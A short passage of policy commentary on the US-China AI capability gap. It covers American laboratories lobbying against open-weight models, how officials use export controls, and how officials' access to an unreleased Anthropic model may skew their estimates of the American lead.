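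American laboratories' lobbying against open-weight models is clearer evidence of commercial pressure than of a small gap in capability, because a cheap model can take customers from a better one. Some observers still treat the lobbying as evidence of how good Chinese models are. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the American laboratories were "clearly worried", because otherwise their chief executives would have little reason to lobby.

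American officials can defend the export controls by citing a small gap as evidence that China is a threat or a large one as evidence that the controls work. Some officials have also seen an American model that the public could not use, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations for testing. They have no comparable access to unreleased Chinese models. If Chinese laboratories are holding back better models, officials who compare unreleased American models with public Chinese ones will overestimate the American lead.
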